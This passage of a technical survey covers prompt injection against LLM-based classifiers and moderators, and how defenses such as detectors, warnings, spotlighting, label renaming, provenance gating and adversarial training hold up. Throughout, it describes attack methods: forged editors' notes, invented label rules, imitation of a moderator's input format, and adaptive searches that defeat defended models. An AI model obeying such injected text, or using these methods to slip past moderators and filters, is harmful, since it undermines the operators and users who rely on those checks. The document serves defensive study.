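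A combined gate that raised an alarm if the two phrasings disagreed or confidence was low still missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. On gpt-6-luna, the two phrasings disagreed on 7% of clean calibration articles, so no confidence threshold could keep the gate's false alarms to 5%.

A second model should do better against the plain note, which redirected Kimi-K3 less than half as often as it redirected gpt-6-luna. Even if every article that redirected Kimi-K3 also redirected gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 must have given a different answer on at least two in five of the articles that redirected gpt-6-luna. This advantage disappears when the attacker adds one more sentence.

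### Detectors that read the text first

A program can use another classifier to screen the text for injections before or while the main classifier reads it, instead of checking the answer.

The simplest screens look for odd text. One measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails that tried to make an assistant leak a passport number. When set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught about 70% of the attacks that ended in strings of random tokens, but none of those written in ordinary language. It would probably also miss a false editors' note, which is written in ordinary language.

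Other detectors learn from examples of known attacks. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) converted 467,057 malicious and harmless prompts into lists of numbers and trained standard machine learning methods to separate them. Their best detector combined many decision trees. They report that its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm) were both 0.867, but its AUROC was only 0.764.

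These figures can't all describe the malicious prompts, because a detector with that precision and recall on them would have an AUROC of at least 0.83. The precision and recall are probably averages over both classes, and more than three quarters of the prompts were harmless. If the AUROC also comes from the detector's yes-or-no verdicts, the detector caught only about 57% of the malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. Before duplicates were removed, about 97% of the prompts came from a single one of the six public datasets, so the test also provides little evidence about attacks of a different style.

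In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) tested eight defences against unfamiliar attacks. They extended two existing benchmarks with new kinds of injected text and with inputs that mix several tasks. They report that defences that had done well on their original benchmarks showed clear weaknesses on the new one, though they had an interest in that result because they were proposing a defence of their own.

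### Asking a language model to look for instructions

A general language model can do the screening without training on attacks. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, ask such a model to check a piece of data for an injected prompt and copy out any it finds. A program then finds the copied words in the data, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The model doing the task then receives the cleaned data.

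DataSentinel, also from 2025, tells a detection model to repeat a secret key and puts the suspect text after this instruction. If the key is missing from the reply, the program treats the text as containing an injection. DataSentinel deliberately trains the detection model to be easy to redirect, so that an injection is more likely to make it omit the key.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DataSentinel, compared these methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel. The table also includes a version of DeBERTa that the company ProtectAI trained to spot injections.

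| Detector | Clean data flagged (%) | Injected data missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained DeBERTa | 28.4 | 22.0 |
| DataSentinel | 0.1 | 48.8 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At least one of four attack wordings succeeded for 55% of the attackers' goals against an undefended agent built on GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 also served as the detector, no attack succeeded. The same model could therefore spot injected instructions that it would have followed while doing another task.

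An automated search that adapted its attacks to PromptArmor succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but the search may have been weak. The best texts it found succeeded 37% of the time on an undefended agent, compared with 70% for texts from a search that had targeted the undefended agent. Shi, Lin and colleagues noticed that adaptive attacks on Gemini sometimes did worse than ready-made ones, and suspect that a defended system gives a search too little useful feedback to find better attacks, even if they exist.

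These results concern agents, and each injected text in AgentDojo gives the agent a new task, such as sending money. PromptArmor looks for a task that conflicts with the user's, and *PromptSleuth* also assumes that every attacker is trying to insert an unauthorised task. Both could miss a false editors' note, which inserts no task and concerns the question the classifier is supposed to answer. A planted test, which checks whether the model still repeats a key, could miss it too, because a note about an article's topic gives the model no reason to stop. None of these studies tested such notes. An operator could tell a prompted detector to look for claims about the verdict as well as orders, but the detector would then have to tell forged notes from genuine ones.

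### When the text redirects the detector

Shi, Lin and colleagues point out that any detector that reads the suspect text can itself be injected. The attacker can address the detector directly, as Marco Buono did with GPT-3 in 2022. In a 2025 case from the security company HiddenLayer, which Yao and colleagues cite, injected text made the model that was checking an input give a confidence below the threshold for flagging it. If the detector is separate from the classifier, the attacker needs one text that works on two models given different questions, which should be harder than fooling one.

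The Gemini team also built a detector that sees only the user's request and the assistant's proposed action, not the suspect text, and judges whether the action plausibly follows from the request. If the user asked for a summary of an email and the assistant is about to send an email, the detector raises an alarm. The team found it the strongest of the detectors they tested, even against adaptive attacks. It is weakest against attacks whose goal resembles the user's. For example, if the user asks the assistant to forward work emails, the detector may miss an injection that changes the address.

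A classifier is the extreme case of that weakness because it is always asked to choose a label, and every label on the list is a plausible reply. A checker that received only the question "Is this message spam?" and the answer "non-spam" would have no reason to flag the answer. To judge whether the label is right, the checker has to read the message, and then the injected text can influence the checker too.

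### What false alarms cost

Shi, Lin and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 spam emails that contained no injected text, each paired with ten requests for a summary. Their detector that read the emails, Google's moderation model ShieldGemma, flagged 82.1% of these cases when the assistant was Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% when it was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team believes this happened because spam resembles the harmful content ShieldGemma was trained to flag, and expects that training on injections alone would lower the rate. Until then, the problem is worst for spam filters and moderators, which most need protection but receive dubious text all day.

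Injected text is also usually rare. If 10 of 10,000 texts contain an injection, then at the rates in the table above, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 would catch all 10 and wrongly flag about 56 honest texts. The trained DeBERTa would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 2,840. Rejecting every text that DeBERTa flags would shut out more than a quarter of honest authors.

Deleting the suspicious passage, as PromptArmor does, does less harm than rejecting the whole text. A spam message is still spam without its injected sentence, so the filter can judge it normally. But if the deleted passage was a genuine editors' note, the classifier loses useful evidence, and a post that quotes an attack to explain it may stop making sense.

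Low error rates also require a capable detector. Shi, Zhu and colleagues ran PromptArmor on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model flagged 63% of clean data when it answered directly and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first. The 8-billion model missed 27% of injections without reasoning and 16% with it. Only the 32-billion model came close to GPT-4.1. An operator who chose a classifier of two to four billion parameters to save money would need a much larger model to screen every text the classifier reads.

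## Can a prompted classifier be made to ignore instructions in its input?

Several defences make a classifier ignore most injected instructions to abandon its task. They work much less well against false claims and invented rules about the label, because the classifier still has to read the text for evidence. The defences needing the fewest resources change only the prompt, others add a second call to the model, and those needing the most retrain it.

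### Warning the model

A developer can add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to trust or obey the text it is judging. This did little on the models of 2023. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested documents that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. About 60% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a warning in the system message barely changed that rate.

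Some newer models benefit more. Gros and Gleave (2026) used seven models as judges in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, a preprint from the research organisation FAR.AI. In one task, the judge was given a maths question and a reference answer and had to mark a candidate answer correct or incorrect. The attacker tried to get text that contained no solution marked correct. For each model and prompt, the researchers ran 18 automated searches for a text that worked, then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. The table shows the average percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded.

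| Judge | No warning | Warning in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 52 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 81 |

The warning almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 but did little to protect the smaller model in the same family. Each search for an attack text tended to find either a very successful one or nothing useful, so the averages are noisy, and small changes such as those for Haiku and Gemma may be due to chance.

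The successful texts typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that someone had already verified the answer or that the judge had to accept it. The warning therefore protected GPT-5.4 against claims similar to the false editors' note. But a judge with the reference answer in its prompt can check such a claim, while a classifier sorting ambiguous posts often can't. When the judges instead rated answers from 1 to 10, the warning didn't help GPT-5.4 (15% without it, 16% with it) or Sonnet (80% without it, 89% with it).

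The most direct test on classifiers is in a peer-reviewed conference paper by Liu, Tang and Tung (2026). *Reasoning Hijacking* used general models to detect toxic comments, negative reviews and spam, and compared ordinary injected orders with an invented rule. The rule defines the label by a feature the text lacks, and a few lines of reasoning then apply the rule to the text. For instance, an email might include a rule that only messages with links count as spam, followed by a note that this email has none. The added text contains no order and no new task.

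The table shows how often each kind of text reversed a correct label on Gemma 3 27B, in percent. The "sandwich" prompt puts instructions before and after the text.

| Task | Injected text | No defence | Warning | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Order to ignore instructions | 99 | 5 | 98 |
| Toxic comments | Invented rule | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Negative reviews | Order to ignore instructions | 95 | 2 | 94 |
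| Negative reviews | Invented rule | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Spam | Order to ignore instructions | 100 | 22 | 90 |
| Spam | Invented rule | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The warning stopped most of the orders but had no effect on the invented rule. Liu, Tang and Tung also added four small instructions to the developer's prompt, such as a required output format. Under the invented rule, the model still followed three of the four on 98% of inputs. It was doing the developer's task with the attacker's definition of spam, so a warning against outside instructions did not help.

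*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports a better result against false claims. It tested GPT-4o mini as a classifier of computer logs, with entries that claimed to come from a security administrator. With a simple prompt, these claims made the model label 68% of malicious logs harmless. A more structured prompt cut this to 15%. Cleaning the logs first gave 22%, and restricting the model's output, which doesn't stop it from reading the claim, gave 33%, so neither extra measure improved on the structured prompt.

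Text that imitates a moderator's input format is a separate problem. Kanwat added a warning to the policy that Shieldstral reads, but the imitation attack succeeded just as often. Like an invented rule, the imitation contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

### Marking the untrusted text

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft used the name "spotlighting" for three ways of showing a model which part of its input came from outside. In each, the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

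- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that "great match last night" becomes "great^match^last^night".
- Encoding converts the whole text into a form such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

The tests used 1,000 generated documents containing the keyword attack. Delimiting halved the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too. Datamarking lowered the rate on a summarization task from about 50% to 3.1%. The developer can choose a marking character that ordinary text never contains, and the program can delete any copies the attacker types. Encoding lowered the rate to 0% for summarization and 1.8% for question answering.

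Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard tasks, including sorting film reviews by sentiment. Encoding reduced it sharply because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

These figures measure how often a model printed a keyword, an answer that a classifier's program would reject anyway. The film-review test measured only how much the defence hurt performance on clean text. Marking might also fail to stop a false editors' note. The Gemini team, Shi, Lin and colleagues, inserted a warning marker into emails every eight characters and found that this helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to act on them. The team expects it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. A false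 editors' note doesn't depend on a trigger phrase, and a model that understands the marked article well enough to sort it will probably understand the note as well.

In Birur and colleagues' tests, attackers' base64 disguises failed, but nobody had told the model to decode them. A developer who encodes the input tells the model to decode all of it, including any false claims.

Another variant generates new separators for each request, so that an attacker cannot learn them in advance. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), this cut the success of one attack from 88 to 38 out of 100 attempts, compared with fixed separators. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop was only from 45 to 38, which could be chance. When Kanwat fenced off the content or escaped its special characters to separate it from the rest of the moderator's prompt, the imitation attack still succeeded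 88% to 93% of the time.

### Renaming the labels

Injected text often names the label the attacker wants. Label Disguise Defense replaces the labels with other words, so that "negative" is no longer one of the permitted answers. The developer shows the model a few examples in which, say, "good" stands for positive reviews and "bad" for negative ones. The program then converts the model's answer back to the original label.

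*Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) tested classifiers on 200 film reviews, each ending with a one-line instruction to classify it as the opposite of its true label. When the prompt gave no examples or new names for the labels, this instruction cut GPT-5's recorded accuracy from 93% to 47.5%, so a plain instruction that names a label can still work on some models.

The current version of the paper re-analyses saved averages from the original experiment, because the code and individual answers are no longer available. It compares eight pairs of new names with ordinary few-shot prompting, in which the examples use "positive" and "negative". Four of the pairs, such as "happy" and "sad", suggest good and bad, and the other four, such as "cat" and "dog", do not. The table shows the percentage of attacked reviews classified correctly for five of the nine recorded models.

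| Model | Original names | Average of four suggestive pairs | Best of all eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 | 64 | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89 | 83 | 88 |
| Mistral Large | 85 | 78 | 83 |

The suggestive pairs beat the original names on average for only three of the nine models. For seven models, at least one pair beat the original names, but Li and Shan picked the best pair after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose in advance, and a bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy. With strings of punctuation as labels, GPT-5 classified only 2% of the reviews correctly.

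A better score on attacked reviews may also hide a worse score on clean ones. Let $C(a)$ be the accuracy on clean reviews with label names $a$, $A(a)$ the accuracy on attacked reviews, and $L(a)=C(a)-A(a)$ the loss caused by the attack. If $a_0$ stands for the original names, then

$$A(a)-A(a_0)=\big[C(a)-C(a_0)\big]+\big[L(a_0)-L(a)\big].$$

Suppose the original names give 90% accuracy on clean reviews and 60% on attacked ones, while the new names give 80% and 65%. The new names are 5 points better under attack because the attack lowers their accuracy by 15 points instead of 30, which outweighs the 10 points they lose on clean reviews. If few reviews carry an attack, the new names lower overall accuracy. Li and Shan cannot tell whether their gains came from higher accuracy on clean reviews or from less damage by the attack, because they have no results for clean reviews with the same examples.

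Label Disguise Defense could fail if an attacker learns the new names, for instance by guessing or from a leaked prompt, and asks for "bad" instead of "negative". Li and Shan did not test this. The attacker may not need to learn the new names, because a model can translate the original ones into them. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash answered with option letters, but a note that named only the topic still hijacked the classification of nearly every article when it claimed certainty. Those prompts stated which topic each letter stood for, while Label Disguise Defense teaches its names only by example, so translation may be harder there.

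### Asking again without the outsiders' text

The program can also remove outside text from the decision. Wang and colleagues, whose attack changed correct decisions with comments that added no facts, propose a defence called the Provenance Gate. It suits a case made up of a record $s_0$, entries $A$ from people authorised to change the facts, and comments $U$ from anyone else. The model decides once with everything included and, if necessary, a second time on

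$$s_0\oplus A,$$

without the outside comments. The program uses the second decision and puts any change caused by $U$ on hold. This costs at most one extra call to the model.

The gate's output does not depend on $U$, so no wording in the comments can change it. In the experiments, the gate blocked every attack that Wang and colleagues replayed, while still letting authorised updates change the decision. But a stranger's accurate correction cannot change the decision either.

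The gate works only if the software knows who wrote each part of the input and some trustworthy text remains after it removes the untrusted parts. A support ticket with comments from other people may meet both conditions, but an email in a spam filter does not, because the attacker wrote all of it.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a language model to treat instructions and data differently. StruQ puts explicit separators between the developer's or user's prompt and the data, then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the right response follows the prompt and ignores any instructions in the data. SecAlign, its successor, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same injected input, teaching it to prefer the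 one that does the original task over the one that obeys the injection. For a spam filter, that could mean preferring "spam" to whatever the email demanded.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, ranks the parts of a conversation by authority. The system message ranks above the user's message, which ranks above results returned by outside tools. OpenAI trains the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI uses this method in GPT-4o mini and the GPT-5 series.

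These methods target injected orders, and on classifiers they mostly stop only those. When Liu, Tang and Tung tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, most of the injected orders reversed fewer than 20% of correct labels. An invented rule reversed 47% to 59% under StruQ. Under SecAlign, it reversed 15% for toxic comments, 23% for reviews and 55% for spam. One attack that leads up to its order gradually still reversed 85% of labels on the spam task under SecAlign.

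Gros and Gleave put the untrusted text, a candidate answer, in the lowest-ranked place in the hierarchy by presenting it as if a tool had returned it. They expected this to protect the classifier, but it usually made the maths judges easier to redirect. The attack success rate rose from 75% to 97% on GPT-5.4 mini, and from 57% to 91% on Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 63% of the time when the tool layout was combined with a warning, and 2% of the time with the warning alone. Across 60 comparisons on three kinds of judging task, the tool layout was measurably worse in 29 and better in one.

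Gros and Gleave suggest that training has taught models to rely on tools for facts, so a claim that an answer has been verified is more convincing when it seems to come from a tool. A ranking of who may give a model instructions doesn't determine whose factual claims it should accept, and for a classifier the factual claims matter more.

A model's resistance can also depend on the form attacks took during its training. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems to resist misleading follow-up messages. These attacks succeeded 18% of the time on average across six saved versions of the model. When the researchers presented the same attacks as retrieved documents, the rate rose to 53%.

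Mishra and colleagues varied the presentation during training and rewarded the model for keeping a correct answer when new evidence was invalid and for changing a wrong answer when the evidence was valid. The success rate of attacks in retrieved documents then fell from 65.5% to 6.1%, and the model got 78% to 82% of unattacked problems right. This approach seems promising for classifiers because it trains the model to judge evidence, including false claims that somebody has verified an answer, and not only to refuse orders. But they tested it on arithmetic, where the model can work out the answer for itself.

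Fine-tuning a model for a single task, as Jatmo does, goes further and takes the instructions out of the input altogether.

### Training a moderator to score the worst part

An attacker can imitate a moderator's input format so that the moderator judges a harmless text the attacker has supplied and clears the harmful request beside it. Kanwat's defence against this attack requires a whole text's harm score to be at least as high as that of its most harmful part.

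Let $f_0$ be the harm score given by a frozen copy of the original moderator, $c$ the whole text, and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ its parts, which Kanwat knows because a program generates the training attacks. The target $T$, which is the score that the moderator learns to give, is

$$T=\max\{f_0(c),\,f_0(s_1),\,\dots,\,f_0(s_n)\}.$$

Suppose a harmful request scores 0.97 alone and the attached harmless sentence scores 0.01. The imitation causes the original moderator to score the combined text 0.02. The target is the largest of the three scores, 0.97, so the moderator learns to flag the combined text despite the imitation. If the request had scored 0.03, the target would be 0.03, and the moderator would learn to let the text through.

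Kanwat also tried using only the original request's score as the target, instead of the maximum. This stopped the imitation attacks about as well, but the moderator learned to disregard whatever followed the imitation, so an attacker could have hidden a harmful request there. It flagged only 0.8% of harmless texts that had harmful text attached after an imitation, while the moderator trained with the maximum flagged all of them.

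Kanwat trained the moderator Shieldstral on 16,250 examples, including 1,250 harmless texts laid out as forms, chat logs or similar. The test used families of attack, harmless attachments and imitation questions that did not appear in training. The original model cleared 75% of attacked texts, while the trained model cleared 0.8% in one run and 1.6% in another. Special tokens that mark where the content begins and ends, and that the content cannot produce, did not help without training and improved the result by less than a percentage point with it.

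The AUROC on clean texts fell by at most 0.01, from 0.81 to 0.80, although the test was too small to show that the true loss stays within the limit Kanwat had set. The moderator learns from its own original scores, so it keeps its original misses and still catches only about 47% of harmful texts. Training on the true labels instead raised this to about 84%, but that version flagged 13% to 15% of harmless texts, up from 6%, and usually missed harmful text placed after an imitation.

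Training with this rule also made Qwen3Guard, like Llama Guard 3, flag many more harmless texts that carried a harmless imitation.

| Moderator | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.5 | 25.9 |

The training protected Llama Guard 3 against unseen attack families, whose success rate fell from 82% to 2.5%. But false flags rose much more on Llama Guard 3 than on Shieldstral, and Kanwat does not know why.

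### What adaptive attacks mean for the reported rates

Adaptive attacks, by people who know the defence or can query the system and adjust, still defeat much of this.

Yang and colleagues attacked models trained with StruQ and SecAlign by guiding a standard kind of automated search with copies of the model saved at different stages of its defensive training. This raised the search's success rate from near zero to as much as 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign. An outsider does not have those copies, but someone with the weights of the original and defended models could approximate them. Some of the attack texts also worked on a defended model that the researchers had not used to develop them. The attacks made the models print a fixed word rather than a chosen label.

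Kanwat's own search defeated the trained Shieldstral on 47 of 50 harmful requests, using up to 300 scored queries for each. Most of the successful attacks placed the imitation where the training examples rarely had it. For 26 of the 47, the search also found ordinary harmless text, with no imitation, that got the request past the classifier. Adding the special tokens lowered the total from 47 to 34.

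Attacks on the same moderator can therefore succeed about 1% or 94% of the time, depending on the attacker. The low figure measures resistance to attacks resembling those Kanwat had thought of. A reported rate is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, because the researchers may not have found the best attack. Even many attempts don't guarantee a thorough test. Another of Kanwat's searches tried 684 variations of the known attack patterns on each request and defeated the trained moderator on only 4 of 50 requests. The successful search used fewer queries, but it could use the scores as a guide and draw on new material.

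The low rates still matter when attackers send a prepared text once and never see a score, as most job applicants do. A spammer who can test messages against the same filter is closer to the adaptive case. Hiding the scores would make this testing harder, but the spammer could still see whether a message gets through.

The 2% for GPT-5.4 with a warning is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed list of attacks, because each search looked for attacks that would succeed with the warning in place. At least three quarters of the 18 searches found none. But the 2% is an average over all the searches, and a real attacker who ran 18 would use only the best result.

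## Is a classifier that takes written instructions worth the added exposure?

Even the better defences miss some injected text, so an operator who chooses a prompted classifier has to accept that attackers will change some of its verdicts. But the operator can change the rules by editing a paragraph. Whether that is worth the added exposure depends mostly on how often the rules change and how many people try to inject instructions.

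### Rules as editable text

A platform that keeps its policy in the prompt does not have to relabel old examples whenever the rules change. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that such relabelling is often impractical. A written policy is most useful when a harm is new. When a new kind of scam appears, a moderator can describe it in two sentences before anyone has enough labelled examples to train a classifier. One model can also serve communities with different rules. For example, a forum for people recovering from eating disorders could ban calorie-counting tips that a running club allows.

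Small changes to how a rule is written can change the labels a classifier gives, though. Palla and colleagues at Spotify took 2,115 playlist requests that moderators of a music platform had labelled as harmless or as breaking a particular rule. They asked GPT-4o mini to label the requests under several versions of the same policy, which differed in punctuation, length or layout but hardly in meaning. Versions with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and wordy versions the lowest. A version with altered punctuation scored 0.7890 and a shortened one 0.7897, a difference well within chance, but they labelled some requests differently. Two prompts that each get 79 of 100 requests right could disagree on as many as 42 of them if their errors did not overlap.

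An editor who only tidies the wording of a rule can therefore reverse verdicts on individual posts without changing the average accuracy. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings and recording every change and the reason for it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) add in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that how quickly a rule can change depends on how long people take to write, evaluate and try out the new prompt. That should still be faster than relabelling and retraining, but it takes longer than editing a sentence.

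Neumann and colleagues give injected text as one reason why a written policy alone cannot guarantee how a model will moderate, while Palla and colleagues leave it out of the five challenges they list. Neumann and colleagues conclude that such models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot be held accountable for its decisions. They also note that some volunteer moderators may keep their prompts secret so that rule-breakers can't work around them. In a community that writes its own rules, secrecy means that members can't check which rules the model applies. Secrecy also may not provide much protection, since in an exploratory test by Kanwat, an attacker who could only guess at the question the moderator had to answer succeeded as often as one who knew it.

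### Does better instruction-following make hijacking easier?

A classifier that applies new rules well has to be good at following written instructions, and attackers can write instructions too. *Silent Egress* (2026), a preprint about AI agents, argues that a model which followed instructions perfectly would also carry out injected ones. But the developer can instruct the model to ignore any orders in the text it classifies. A perfectly obedient model's response would then depend on which source it ranked higher, and only experiments can show what happens in practice.

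Some of the earliest evidence on injected instructions came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions they contained. After several examples, the prompt ended with a sentence containing a command. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report that models improved with scale until training reached about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, probably because the smallest could not do the task at all. Beyond that point, every series of models got worse. Some of the worst results at large scale came from models with extra training on human ratings.

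The contest scored this task by loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct continuation. Loss can rise even if no more attacks succeed. If $p$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the attacker's word remains the most likely, loss rises from 0.92 to 2.30, but the attack succeeds both times.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in the largest version. It kept falling on four others, including prompt injection. With one worked example in the prompt, performance recovered on that task too, but the largest model still did little or no better than one with a billion parameters. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024) reports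 that one example also prevented the decline in Llama 2 models, and that the decline reversed in two GPT-3.5 models trained on code or instructions.

In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) conclude that neither a model's size nor its skill at following instructions necessarily predicts how well it resists injected instructions. They tested eight chat models. Each had to answer a question from search results that also contained a second, injected question, and its prompt told it to ignore instructions in the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 resisted best. Zephyr-7B did worst, although it scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow users' instructions. Vicuna-33B scored slightly lower on that test, 89.0%, but was more robust than most of the other open models.

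Two papers from 2025 nevertheless claim that more capable models are easier to hijack. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* bases this on 2022 experiments with GPT-3-era models and claims that the pattern has lasted. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, attacks most often redirected the models whose output best matched the reference answers. The newest commercial model in that comparison was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

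The recent evidence closest to classification comes from ranking, in which a model picks the document most relevant to a search. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a document the model had not chosen and added text that either told the model to choose it or redefined relevance in its favour. Larger models were generally easier to redirect. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the attack's success rate rose almost steadily with size, but Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed no regular pattern. Two Flan-T5 models, which use a separate encoder to read the input, resisted strongly. Yin and colleagues credit this design, but Flan-T5 was the only family with it in the study, and small encoders were among the easiest classifiers to redirect in other tests.

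Agents show a different pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to take a harmful action and conceal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but with only 13 models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on a test of academic knowledge, across 19 models.

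Newer models are not reliably safer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5 Nano. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that an injected instruction to abandon the task worked in 96% of trials on GPT-4.1 mini, 68% on the older GPT-4o mini and none on Claude Haiku 4.5.

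Low attack success rates on weak models can also be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on injections from real web pages and found that small models were the most susceptible. Attacks succeeded in 4.2% of runs on small models and 1.2% on large ones. But some attacks counted as failures only because the model broke down before producing usable output. The smallest models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were probably also too weak to follow the injected command.

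The results since 2023 don't support a general rule that better models are easier to hijack, although the ranking study is reason for caution with classifiers. How each company trains its models probably matters more. An operator who wants a stronger model to apply a complicated policy would therefore have to measure its resistance to injected instructions on their own task.

### One model behind two interfaces

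How a program calls a model also affects the model's exposure. Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's Decisions API and through the ordinary chat interface, where they asked for a single letter. They used the same 990 pairs of a record and a wrong answer on both interfaces, but searched separately for effective text on each. The table counts only records that the model answered correctly before the attack.

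| Interface | Attacks that produced the chosen wrong answer (%) | Records on which every wrong answer was obtainable (%) | Cost per success (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | 88.2 | 77.2 | 0.7 |
| Chat, no reasoning | 76.5 | 45.2 | 4.8 |
| Chat, low reasoning | 61.3 | 36.0 | 5.9 |
| Chat, high reasoning | 59.9 | 33.1 | 6.0 |

The interface with the fixed list of answers was easier to attack. Text written for the Decisions API worked only 28% of the time when the experimenters sent it once through chat, so an attacker would need to know which interface the operator uses, or test against it. Reasoning reduced successful attacks and raised the share of pairs the model answered correctly without an attack from about 96% to 98%. It also makes each post slower and more expensive to classify.

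The experiment doesn't show why the interfaces differ. The chat version had no system prompt, never showed the model the option names that the injected text used, and returned no probabilities. Birur and colleagues estimated the probabilities by asking nine times and counting the answers, so the attack search had coarser feedback. Some of the 12-point gap between the Decisions API and chat without reasoning may reflect a weaker attack rather than a stronger classifier. The only evidence that both interfaces use the same weights is that they report the same model name.

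Chat also leaves the operator without probabilities for a confidence gate, which matters more for ordinary mistakes than for hijacks.

### A break-even calculation

A prompted classifier can be worth using even if attackers sometimes redirect it, provided that it is enough better on the remaining inputs. Let $q_P$ be the share of inputs that the prompted classifier gets right without an attack, and $q_F$ the share that the fixed-label classifier gets right. Attackers add injected text to a share $a$ of inputs, and the text reverses a share $b$ of the verdicts that would have been correct. If injected text has no effect on the fixed-label classifier, the prompted one does better as long as

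$$q_P(1-ab)>q_F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a<\frac{1-q_F/q_P}{b}.$$

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose the prompted classifier has an accuracy of 92%, the fixed-label one has 88%, and half of the attacks succeed. The two are equally accurate when attackers touch $(1-0.88/0.92)/0.5$, or 8.7%, of inputs. If attackers touch 5%, the prompted classifier's accuracy falls to 89.7%, which is still higher than the fixed-label classifier's. At 10%, it falls to 87.4%, which is lower.

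For moderation, though, the operator should compare recall, the share of violating posts that each classifier flags, instead of overall accuracy. People who follow the rules have no reason to inject anything, so the attacks concentrate in the violating posts. If recall is 90% for the prompted classifier and 80% for the fixed-label one, and the success rate is the same 50%, the two break even when $(1-0.80/0.90)/0.5$, or 22%, of violating posts contain an injection.

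Overall accuracy can hide a serious drop in recall. Suppose 5% of all posts break the rules and every one of them carries an attack. The prompted classifier's recall falls from 90% to 45%, far below the fixed-label classifier's 80%. Its accuracy falls only from 92% to 89.75%, which is still higher than the fixed-label classifier's 88%.

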